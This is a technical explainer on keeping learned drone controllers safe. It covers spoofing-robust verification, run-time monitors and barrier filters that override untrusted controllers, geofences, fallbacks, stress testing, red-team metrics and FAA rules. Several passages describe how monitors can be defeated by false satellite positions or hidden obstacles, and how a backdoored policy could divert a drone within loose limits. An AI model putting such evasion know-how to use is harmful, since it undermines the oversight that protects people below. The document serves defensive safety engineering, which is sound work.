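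There may be no controller that can satisfy both properties against such an intruder, because the drone might have to leave its corridor to avoid a collision. The engineer then has to assume limits on the intruder's speed and agility, or allow the drone to land. A limit on deviation is easier to prove if the drone enforces it regardless of what the intruder does. In the earlier example of a drone that brakes 200 metres from its route, the 250-metre limit follows from its speed and braking, so the proof doesn't need a model of the intruder. Keeping clear of the intruder would still require a separate proof.

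A false position undermines even this proof, because the proof applies to the estimated position. It guarantees that the small steering network brings the offset it receives down towards zero. If spoofing makes the drone appear 2 metres further left than it is, the network therefore steers it to 2 metres right of its route.

Verification can allow for a position error by covering every error up to a set limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses this kind of uncertainty. If a proof shows that the estimated position stays within 250 metres of the route, and the error never exceeds 30 metres, the true position stays within 280 metres. The 30-metre limit has to come from outside the proof, for example from a second sensor that the attacker can't falsify. If the false position can drift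 without limit, the drone can end up any distance from its route.

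## Run-time monitors, fallback controllers and geofences

A developer who can't prove in advance that a learned controller is safe can still restrict what it does in flight. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted program checks each action of an untrusted controller and overrides the controller before the drone crosses a safety limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this because testing and proofs can't cover every situation a learned system will encounter. But the trusted program also depends on the drone's reported position, so a false position can cause it to make errors too.

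### The controller, the monitor and the fallback

At each control step, the learned controller proposes an action, such as continuing north at 20 metres per second. The monitor predicts where that action would take the drone and checks whether the drone could still stay within its limits afterwards. If it could, the monitor passes the action through unchanged. If not, a fallback controller takes over and, for example, brings the drone to a hover.

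The monitor has to act early, because a crash can become unavoidable before the drone has crossed any of its limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. The paper therefore calls a situation safe only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on.

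Engineers call this combination of an untrusted controller, a monitor and a simple safe controller the Simplex architecture. They originally proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Amazon's MK30, which has a separate monitoring computer and a backup controller, appears to have a similar design.

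A company can retrain its network without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor treats every controller the same way. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model used to derive the guarantee. For example, the monitor may act too late if a heavy parcel makes the drone brake more slowly than the model predicts.

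A system of this kind has prevented a crash when the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter jet, which then went into a dive. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicted the impact, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The standards organisation ASTM has published a design framework for such systems, F3269. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only drones. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. It divides the trusted part into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These must be as reliable as a safety assessment requires, but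 the complex function they supervise can be software that couldn't pass conventional certification. One appendix works through the example of a machine-learning autopilot. The developer still has to derive the requirements for a particular drone.

### Braking in time

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 20 metres per second. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 4 metres per second each second. Its stopping distance is

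20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

so the monitor has to intervene at least 60 metres before the wall. At 10 metres per second, 17.5 metres would be enough.

A simple switch would let the drone fly at full speed up to that point and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. It is a number h(x), calculated from the drone's situation x, that is zero or more when the drone is safe. The monitor permits only actions for which

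dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, h can fall by at most 20 per second when it is 40, by at most 5 per second when it is 10, and not at all when it reaches zero. If h starts above zero, it therefore never becomes negative.

The guarantee holds only if the drone can always carry out a permitted action. If h were simply the distance to the wall, the condition would let the drone fly at 20 metres per second until it was 40 metres away, which is too close to stop. The designer can avoid this by subtracting the braking distance. Leaving out the reaction time for now, that gives

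h = d − v² / 8

where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. The barrier condition then limits the acceleration to at most 4 × (αh / v − 1). The table shows this limit for a drone still flying at 20 metres per second, with α at 0.5.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 60 m | +2 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

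The reaction time adds 10 metres to every distance in the first column, so full braking begins at 60 metres, as before. A typical filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. If the controller proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the limit is −2, the drone brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

### Filters in flight

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, flew a real drone with both a learned policy and a barrier filter. They trained the policy to fly from depth images and tested it at up to 7.5 metres per second, including in a forest. The filter finds the nearest obstacle point in the depth data and corrects the policy's acceleration if necessary. Each correction took about 91 microseconds to calculate, and the filter intervened in about 13% of control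 steps in simulation. But the policy and the filter use the same depth camera, so an attack that hid an obstacle from the camera would mislead both.

*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter with a more reliable source of position. A quadrotor made three flights among nine obstacles while an external motion-capture system measured its position 240 times a second. A conventional controller directed it along a straight line, and the filter moved it sideways around the obstacles in the way. Delivery drones have no comparable positioning system, so these flights tested the filter's calculations but not its resistance to false readings.

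A filter can also prevent collisions without getting the drone to its destination. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes maze flights, apparently simulated, in which an untrained policy hit a wall every time. With the filter, the same policy never hit a wall but never reached the goal. Adding the filter only after training could make the drone stop. A policy trained with the filter kept enough forward acceleration to get through the maze.

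The most demanding test of a hostile controller involved a modified F-16. For Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, sometimes deliberately trying to break the limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The system blended the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

action = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

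λ was 0 well inside the limits, where the pilot had full control, and rose towards 1 as the aircraft approached a limit. The aircraft stayed within every limit, including a geofence, a spatial boundary it must not cross. The pilot could give bad commands, and a learned controller with a backdoor would pose a similar problem for the monitor. The result doesn't extend to spoofing, because the pilot couldn't falsify the aircraft's sensors.

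### A geofence independent of the autopilot

Many commercial drones have a geofence, but it usually depends on satellite navigation and runs on the same computer as the autopilot, so one software fault can disable both the geofence and the autopilot. NASA built a separate unit to avoid this. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes the unit as a Simplex architecture. The unit has its own satellite receiver and can also get its position from a network of ground transmitters that works without GPS. The researchers used formal proofs to check the software that detects boundary violations.

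Safeguard calculates two boundaries inside the geofence. When the drone crosses the first, Safeguard sends the autopilot a warning. If the drone still crosses the second, Safeguard ends the flight through a separate connection that the autopilot can't block. The second boundary is as far from the geofence as the drone could travel after termination, so both boundaries move inwards as the drone speeds up.

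In one test, an octocopter flew along a street at 8 metres per second and a height of 30 metres, with a forbidden zone ahead over an intersection. It turned back three times in response to Safeguard's warnings. In another test, the researchers had the autopilot ignore the warnings, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone. In a further series of flights, Safeguard only recorded its decisions, and the researchers found no false alarms or missed detections. The paper doesn't give the number of flights in that series, so the result can't establish a failure rate. None of the reported tests involved spoofing, though the team flew close to buildings to make GPS reception worse.

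### When a false position defeats the geofence

A drone can detect a wall with a camera or distance sensor, but a geofence exists only on a map. The drone can tell how close it is only from its position estimate. The designer therefore has to add the largest expected position error to the stopping distance:

margin = 60 metres + position error

If the designer allows for an error of 30 metres, the drone starts to react when the fence appears to be 90 metres away. Suppose spoofing makes the fence appear 40 metres further away than it is. The drone then reacts when the fence is 50 metres ahead and stops 10 metres beyond it. If a wall runs along the fence and the drone's other sensors don't detect it, the drone hits it at about 9 metres per second.

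The PX4 autopilot in Jung's simulation accepted errors of tens of metres, so an adequate margin could be wider than many streets. No fixed margin is enough if the false position keeps drifting. A false speed can also make the monitor underestimate the stopping distance. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second but its estimated speed is 15, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of about 36 metres instead of 60.

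In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested false readings on a real quadrotor inside a geofence that extended 3 metres either side of the centre. An ordinary barrier filter let the drone leave the geofence when they froze one position reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 metres. In an earlier simulation with a larger fence, a half-metre shift did not take the drone past the filter's buffer.

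The improved filter receives two copies of each position and speed reading, eight in all, and assumes that at most one is false. It works out every position consistent with at least seven of them and permits only commands that are safe for all those positions. If no such command exists, the drone stops. This filter brought the drone back inside the fence and kept it there.

The experiment was an easier test of the defence than a delivery would be. The second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and the researchers altered one copy in software. On a delivery, a false satellite signal could reach every satellite receiver on the drone and change several readings together, which would break the assumption that only one is false.

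### Correcting the readings instead of the actions

A drone could also change the inputs to its learned policy. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared this with filtering the policy's actions. They simulated delivery traffic with drones modelled on the MK30, flying at about 20 metres per second. The policy kept the drones apart by changing their speed, and the simulated attacker made nearby drones appear further apart than they were.

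Both methods first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false readings. The action filter then overrode any speed change that failed a barrier condition in that situation. The other method gave the policy that situation as its input and used the speed change it produced. This method assumed an error of up to 42 metres in each drone's position, so the input could place two drones up to 84 metres closer together than the readings showed.

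Zongo and Wei counted how often two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The action filter did not measurably reduce that number. The table shows the average count per simulated run for the other method.

| Largest position error | Readings uncorrected | Readings corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

They attribute this to the action filter looking only one second ahead and disrupting manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. They don't rule out action filters, since a barrier function trained together with the policy might do better. An action filter can also come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, whereas correcting the readings helps only if the policy responds well to the corrected readings.

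The improvement under attack is large, but the correction reverses exactly the kind of error that the simulated attacker introduced. Zongo and Wei assumed that the drones' headings were correct and acknowledge that false headings could defeat the method. Without an attack, close encounters increased from about two to eight in 100 runs per setting, but chance could account for much of that difference.

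### What each fallback can hit

The fallback can itself cause harm, because the monitor may have to use it over a road or a crowd.

| Fallback | What it depends on | Danger over a road or crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Battery power and correct motion readings | Stays above people and may fall if the battery runs out |
| Return | A correct position and a clear route | Flies over more people on the way |
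| Climb | Clear air above | Enters the path of crewed aircraft and has further to fall |
| Land at once | A clear surface below | Brings spinning propellers down onto people or traffic |
| Parachute | Enough height for it to open | Drifts with the wind and may land in traffic |
| Cut the motors | Only a working switch | Falls without control |

Hovering is often a good first response because it gives the drone or its operator time to choose a landing site. The route to the hover has to be clear, and *FastBridge* (2026) describes a filter that checks this by simulating the manoeuvre in advance. But hovering is unreliable if the motion readings are false. The drone at White Sands was hovering when false signals made it descend.

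A drone keeps moving forwards as it falls after its motors are cut. If it loses power at a height of 60 metres while flying at 20 metres per second, it falls for about 3.5 seconds and travels 70 metres forwards, ignoring air resistance. That is 10 metres more than it would need to brake. NASA (2020) ended the flights of two multirotors in mid-air to study the uncertainty in where they fall. In a demonstration described by NASA, Safeguard shut down a drone in flight. The drone fell into a safety net, which a street wouldn't have, and was damaged but possibly repairable.

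A parachute reduces the force of the impact but makes its location harder to control. A 38-kilogram drone descending at 5 metres per second would land with about 475 joules from its descent, plus some from sideways motion in the wind, compared with over 22,000 joules from an unbraked fall from 60 metres. However, the parachute descent from that height would take 12 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry the drone 96 metres. Even a gentle landing on a motorway could cause a serious accident.

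NASA has also tested software that chooses between fallbacks. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 61 flights in which an octocopter's monitoring system only recorded its choices, followed by 54 in which it carried them out. The test range was empty, and the buildings and crowds were virtual.

| Hazard | Fallback |
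|---|---|
| Satellite navigation lost or too uncertain | Land immediately |
| Less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing site |
| Building within 50 feet | Hover |

The software also estimated where the drone would fall if it lost control and how likely it was to cause a casualty there. In one flight, the researchers raised the estimated risk by entering a strong wind into the software, which then ordered an immediate landing over a dense virtual crowd. The drone began to descend before the pilot took over. A controlled landing is better than a fall if a drone is about to fail, but this one was healthy, and over a real crowd it might have been safer to fly on to a clear site.

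### Setting off a fallback on purpose

An attacker might be able to cause a fault that triggers a predictable fallback. Ancel and colleagues didn't test an attack, but in one of their flights a brief drop in the telemetry signal made the autopilot start a return. Someone who could interfere with satellite reception over a road might likewise make a drone land there immediately. The attacker would then have some control over where the drone came down without being able to steer it.

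The danger is greater if a geofence can cut the motors. False signals could make a drone appear to be outside its fence when it is inside and above people, and a unit that relied on those signals would drop the drone onto them. Safeguard's second position source could reveal the disagreement, but two sources alone can't show which is wrong. A third could show which one is wrong, unless the attacker had falsified it too.

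At 20 metres per second, each second spent confirming an alarm adds 20 metres to the stopping distance. As with an unconfirmed intruder, the drone could slow down first and require stronger evidence for a more dangerous fallback. It could also store the locations of roads and open-air crowds before the flight and avoid landing there while it can still fly safely. That map would be of limited use if the drone no longer knew its position, so it would also need a way to check the ground below.

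### Which attacks require independent sensors

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller can still stop attacks that change only the controller's decisions. The table assumes that the monitor works and that the attacker can't change its output.

| Attack | Monitor with the controller's sensors | Monitor with independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the policy | Keeps the drone within its limits if the trigger doesn't affect the monitor's readings | Keeps it within its limits |
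| Tampered command, before the monitor checks it | Keeps the drone within its limits | Keeps it within its limits |
| Printed pattern that hides an obstacle from the camera | May miss the obstacle | Can stop the drone if another sensor detects the obstacle |
| False satellite position | Can let the drone leave its geofence | Can keep it inside if the second position is correct |
| Real aircraft that herds the drone | Confines the diversion to the geofence | Also confines it to the geofence |

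None of these monitors prevents a hijacking that stays within their limits. If the geofence surrounds a whole town, a policy with a backdoor could still take the parcel to the wrong street. A narrow corridor along the planned route would leave it much less room to deviate.

A second sensor provides little protection unless it works differently from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that, for ordinary faults, duplicated systems can fail together, while different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer failures. The same applies to attacks, since a false satellite signal can mislead a second satellite receiver but not a camera that tracks the ground. An attacker might still defeat both by using patches on the ground to mislead the camera, but the two false measurements would have to agree for as long as the diversion lasted.

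## Testing for rare failures and deliberate attacks

A monitor with independent sensors still has to work on a real drone, in real weather, when something goes wrong. A record of safe deliveries is limited evidence that it will. Serious failures should be rare, so even a large fleet has to fly for years before anyone can tell how rare they are, and flights without an attack reveal very little about attacks.

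### How many flights would be enough

Suppose a drone fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per flight hour. The probability that it flies N hours without a failure is

e^(−λN)

If the failure rate λ is 3/N, a drone has about a 5% chance of completing N hours without a failure, and a higher rate makes that chance smaller. After N failure-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

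To demonstrate a rate below one failure in a million hours, an operator needs 3 million hours without a failure. Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, which is about 1,000 hours if each flight lasts 10 minutes.

| Failure-free hours | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 1,000 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 hours | 1 day |
| 50,000 | 1 in about 17,000 hours | 50 days |
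| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000 days, or about 8 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the limit to about 4.7/N, so the operator would need 4.7 million hours in total.

The software also has to stay the same throughout. A company that retrained its networks every three months would collect about 90,000 hours on each version, enough to support an upper limit of one failure in 30,000 hours. Flights with the old version may be relevant if the change was small, but the company would have to justify counting them, because retraining can change a network's output in situations that nobody meant to affect.

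Most of those hours also test very little. Suppose a drone meets a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 hours. Three million hours then contain about 300 encounters. Even if none ends badly, the drone could still mishandle up to 1% of encounters.

### Searching for the most likely collision

Developers can learn more from each hour of testing by choosing the conditions in a simulator. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes how Lee and a larger group used it on prototypes of ACAS X for airliners.

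The simulator needs a model of how likely each event is, such as a change in a pilot's rate of climb. The algorithm chooses the events one step at a time and gives the whole sequence a score:

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + outcome

Here p₁ is the probability of the first event, p₂ is the probability of the second, and so on. The outcome is a large bonus if the aircraft nearly collide. Otherwise it is the negative of the closest distance between them, which guides the algorithm towards a collision before it has found one.

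Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the collision with the highest score is the most likely one. A collision that needs three events with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.01, so it scores higher than one that needs a single event with a probability of 0.001.

The algorithm doesn't require access to the tested system's inner workings. The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state the researchers couldn't see, so they controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the random events. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many random continuations and returns more often to those that have scored well.

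The researchers ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations and found a near collision in 18 of those situations. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond to an advisory, so the other aircraft was above when that pilot began to climb. Other near collisions required a pilot to fly against the advisory before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do.

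The algorithm searched for ways to cause collisions, so the 18% of searches that found a near collision isn't a failure rate. In a separate set of about 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision when using a version of ACAS X was about 0.036%. The algorithm may also have missed possible near collisions in the other 82 searches, so they don't establish that the system is safe.

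A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for events that make one fail but not the other. After a software update, a developer could use it to compare the retrained controller with its predecessor without waiting years for new flight hours. The search would find new weaknesses but wouldn't give an upper limit on the failure rate.

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, autonomous driving and large language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Large language models are neural networks, so the method isn't limited to hand-written software. It would also suit a learned flight controller, because it only needs to observe the controller's behaviour in a simulator.

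### Searching for difficult obstacle layouts

Other tools search for surroundings that an autopilot handles badly. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) describes one that starts with the log of a real flight. Replaying the recorded commands in a simulator doesn't reproduce the flight, because the simulated drone's weight and motors are never quite the same as the real drone's. The tool therefore adjusts the simulation until the simulated drone's path matches the recorded one.

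It then changes the obstacles to bring the drone closer to them. For example, it moves an obstacle 4 metres in each direction and keeps whichever move reduces the clearance. If neither move does, it tries a step half as long. In simulation, this exposed unstable flight close to the conditions of the original flight, and even crashes.

An annual competition now compares such tools on the obstacle-avoidance module of the PX4 autopilot. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. Each tool could run 200 simulations per mission and place up to four boxes, but had to leave the drone a way through. The drone failed a test if it came within 1.5 metres of a box. Six tools competed against the organisers' own on six missions. All seven found failures on at least three missions, and three found them on all six.

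In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tried to reduce the number of slow simulations. They trained a small network on one straight flight past two boxes, using the layout of the boxes to predict the drone's clearance. To reuse the network on other missions, they rotated and shifted a straight part of each mission to match the training flight. They then used it to screen many random layouts and ran only the most promising ones in the full simulator.

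Of 900 full simulations, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, compared with about 10% for the random layouts in the training data. But those random layouts came from the training flight, not the competition missions. The 42% also excludes the 2,716 simulations that produced the training data, 265 of which were failures. Including them lowers the rate to (375 + 265) / (900 + 2,716), or about 18%. The training simulations matter less each time someone reuses the network.

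A simulator can produce a slightly different flight each time, so a reported failure may not happen again. In the 2024 results, a tool called TUMB reported 69 failures on one mission, but when Shrinah and colleagues rescored a sample of at most 20, only 2 met the 1.5-metre criterion. Their own tests were much more repeatable: 53 of a random sample of 60 met it on average over three simulations. However, tests with very different layouts often led to similar flight paths, so many of them may expose the same weakness.

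### From simulated failures to real flights

The competition results come entirely from simulation, whereas *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) also reports field tests with real drones. Its tool, SaFUZZ, tests what happens when an operator's command or an automatic safety response comes at an awkward moment. SaFUZZ found several failures that the drone's developers had missed, and the researchers used the field tests to check the simulated outcomes.

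One failure occurred when an operator switched the drone to a manual mode during take-off. The test failed in all 20 simulations when the command came within the first second and in 65% when it came after 1 to 5 seconds. It never failed when the command came after 5 to 10 seconds. In the 1-to-5-second group, every failure occurred while the autopilot was still in the mode it uses before the mission software takes control. An operator who always waited longer than 5 seconds could fly for years without discovering the problem.

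Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence than failing one, because real flight tends to be harder. *AvoidBench* (2023) compared obstacle-avoidance methods in simulation and on a real drone. At similar levels of difficulty, the methods always did better in simulation.

Learned controllers have the same problem. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), a drone trained in simulation made 25 flights in a real forest. The researchers counted 80% as successful, but with so few flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. The drone also flew less efficiently than it had in the simulator, where simple geometric shapes represented trees.

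A more recent learned policy, *AutoFly* (2026), reached its goal in 60% of indoor flights and collided in 30%. Among trees on a campus, it reached its goal in 55% of flights and collided in 35%. When trained only on real flight data, the policy succeeded in just 10% of indoor flights, and adding ten times as much simulated data raised this to 60%. These figures come from research drones and don't apply to commercial fleets, but they show how far a learned controller can be from one failure in a million hours.

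### The FAA's durability and reliability tests

The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes a process called durability and reliability, which the agency created to approve the designs of some drones, including delivery drones. The company demonstrates the design in real flights. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) provides a method for planning these flights for low-risk drones.

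The test conditions depend on how the company plans to operate the drone. For Amazon's MK27-2, the FAA (2022) first proposed to base the tests on population density, then based them on the limits set for the drone's operating environment. Amazon hadn't asked for approval to fly into known icing, so passing the tests wouldn't show whether the drone can fly safely in those conditions. In its criteria for another delivery drone, the Flirtey F4.5, the FAA (2022) also ruled out tests that need exceptional piloting skill, so a company can't pass only because a pilot with thousands of hours of experience compensated for a poor design.

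How much a passed test shows about rare failures depends mainly on how many hours it ran. Flying a drone for 1,000 hours would probably expose weak motors, short-lived batteries and common software faults. But even if the drone never failed, the upper limit on its failure rate would be one failure per 333 hours, about 3,000 times as high as one per million hours. Lowering the limit to one per million would take 3 million hours without a failure, which is impractical with test flights because ten drones flying eight hours every day would need more than a century.

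Updates are another problem for learned software. The FAA's evaluation of Matternet's M2 delivery drone took four years, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, and a company might retrain a detector many times in that time.

The process does cover part of the security problem. The FAA's later criteria include the command link in the cybersecurity assessment and require the drone to carry out a predetermined action if it loses the link. However, an attacker can deceive the drone's sensors without interfering with the link.

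### Why an attacker breaks the statistics

The rule of three assumes that future flights will resemble past ones. Suppose a drone crashes only when an intruder approaches from a particular angle at a particular speed, and that this happens by chance once in 10 million flight hours. The drone then has a 74% chance of completing 3 million hours without a crash, and its true accident rate is below one per million hours. But an attacker who knows about the weakness can create that encounter on any flight.

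The overall failure rate per flight combines both kinds of flight:

overall rate = (1 − q) × ordinary rate + q × rate under attack

where q is the share of flights that someone attacks. If q was zero in the past, the record contains no information about the last term. Suppose someone now attacks one flight in a million, which is about two a year at 6,000 flights a day, and half of the attacks cause a crash. At six flights per hour, attacks cause 3 crashes per million flight hours, three times the accident rate that the operator spent eight years demonstrating.

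Past flights are also a poor guide to q, because a successful attack can attract imitators and attackers can try again. If a drone resists 90% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Standard adaptive stress testing is unlikely to find deliberate attacks, because it looks for events that are likely in ordinary traffic. An intruder that follows a drone for a minute and turns whenever the drone does is so unlikely that almost any other route to a failure would score higher. To search for attacks, a tester can remove the probabilities from the score and limit what the attacker can do, such as by setting a top speed or a maximum position error. Bertoin and colleagues trained an attacking drone in a search of this kind, and they suggest using reinforcement learning in certification.

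### What a red team should measure

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. When testing a delivery drone, the team should mainly measure how far it can divert the aircraft and whether it can choose where the aircraft goes. The number of images or sensor readings that fool a network doesn't measure this, because the drone may recover.

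| Measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The team's knowledge, equipment and number of attempts | A success rate can't be interpreted without them |
| Greatest distance from the planned route, measured by an outside tracking system | The drone's own log may contain the false position |
| Distance between the drone's final position and a place the team chose beforehand | Distinguishes hijacking from disruption |
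| The same distances with random sensor errors or ordinary objects | Shows how much the design of the attack matters |
| Time and distance flown before the drone or its supervisor responds | Determines what the drone could reach first |
| Landing or crash site, and how many people are normally there | The fallback may cause the harm |
| False alarms on flights without an attack | A defence that often stops deliveries may not stay switched on |

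The team should choose the destination before the flight. Otherwise it could count any large deviation as a success, although a drone that drifts into a random field is much less useful to a hijacker than one that lands in a chosen yard. The team should also vary the timing, because the take-off failure that SaFUZZ found depended on a few seconds, and losing signal over a road can have a different result from losing it over a lawn.

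The team can do most of this testing without endangering anyone. It can first search for failures in simulation, then run the most harmful cases on the drone's real flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. PX4 supports this method, called hardware-in-the-loop simulation. The team can then make a smaller number of flights over empty ground to check whether the failures recur with real motors, wind and cameras. During these flights, it can alter the readings in software instead of transmitting false satellite signals that might affect other aircraft.

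The team then needs to attack a second time, knowing how the defences work, because some defences, such as PercepGuard, fail once attackers adapt to them. After every software update, the operator should also repeat the successful attacks and search for new ones, because a retrained network may resist the old attacks but have a different weakness.

The rule of three also applies to attacks. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 10%, and if 300 fail, it is about 1%. These limits cover only the methods, knowledge and equipment that the team used, so a more capable attacker could still succeed on the first attempt.

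## What regulators and standards require

Regulators want evidence about mechanical failures, collisions and computer security before they let a delivery drone fly regularly over people. Very little of that evidence concerns deliberate deception of the drone's sensors. Most rules specific to learned functions are still drafts or guidance.

### US approvals before Part 108

The FAA's ordinary drone rules, Part 107, cover aircraft under 55 pounds that stay within the operator's sight. The agency can waive the line-of-sight rule for work such as inspecting power lines, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies such as Amazon and Wing therefore hold an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter operators. That certificate covers the company, and the aircraft needs separate approval through an exemption or a type certificate.

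Section 44807 of the federal transport code allows a drone to fly without the usual airworthiness certificate if its size, weight, speed and place of operation mean it wouldn't create a hazard. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) describes this as the existing route for drones over 55 pounds, such as those used in farming. An applicant describes its aircraft and proposes operating limits, as Amazon did in its 2019 petition, and the FAA attaches conditions.

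The FAA decides each case separately, so there is no fixed test of whether a drone can avoid other aircraft. When the FAA let Amazon fly drones beyond the line of sight in 2024, the company said it had demonstrated its detect-and-avoid system to inspectors with real planes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon nearby. A demonstration like this can't establish how rarely the system fails. It also doesn't test whether an attacker could fly close to the drone to force it in a chosen direction, because the pilots helping with the demonstration have no reason to try.

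A type certificate involves more standardised evidence. In its criteria for the Wingcopter 198, a German delivery drone, the FAA (2022) requires the company to complete flight tests without a failure that causes a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery area. The company must also test all software that could affect safety, track changes to it and record its defects. It must demonstrate obstacle and aircraft avoidance only if it wants approval for that function.

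A trained network could meet these software requirements, since no one has to explain its parameters to test it. The same criteria require the company to show that the drone won't lose control or leave its permitted area if it loses GPS. That test doesn't cover a false signal that the drone accepts as real.

### The Part 108 proposal and its status

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace most case-by-case approvals for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) with general rules. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), on 7 August 2025. The White House wanted a final rule by early February 2026, as Daleo reported for FLYING, but the FAA reopened part of the proposal for comment in January. A 2024 law sets a later deadline of 7 December 2026. The White House's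 regulatory review office received the final rule on 10 July and still had it on 3 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The requirements below come from the proposal and may change in the final rule.

Companies would need a permit for smaller, less risky operations or a certificate for larger ones, which the FAA would supervise more closely. Their drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including the load, and wouldn't need a traditional airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, manufacturers would instead test their drones against industry standards and set operating limits for them. They would then declare that the drones comply, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains.

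The value of a manufacturer's declaration of compliance depends on the standards behind it. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) lists software and hardware reliability among the subjects of the airworthiness requirements. The proposal's opening list of about 100 frequently used abbreviations includes detect and avoid, ACAS and its small-drone version sXu, but not artificial intelligence or machine learning. This suggests that a trained network would mainly face the same requirements as other software. If the standard tests only average performance, a manufacturer could then declare compliance without checking how adversarial perturbations affect the network.

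### Who gives way under Part 108

Crewed aircraft generally have priority over drones today. Under the proposal, whether a drone must give way would depend on where it meets the other aircraft and whether that aircraft broadcasts its position, using ADS-B equipment or an approved alternative such as a portable beacon. The table is based on the summary in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the comment period.

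| Where they meet | Crewed aircraft broadcasts | Crewed aircraft doesn't broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Most low-altitude airspace | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |
| Class B or C airspace, around busy airports | Drone gives way | Drone gives way and must be able to detect the aircraft |
| Over the most densely populated areas (Category 5) | Drone gives way | Drone gives way and must be able to detect the aircraft |
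| Near an airport or heliport where the aircraft is taking off or landing | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |

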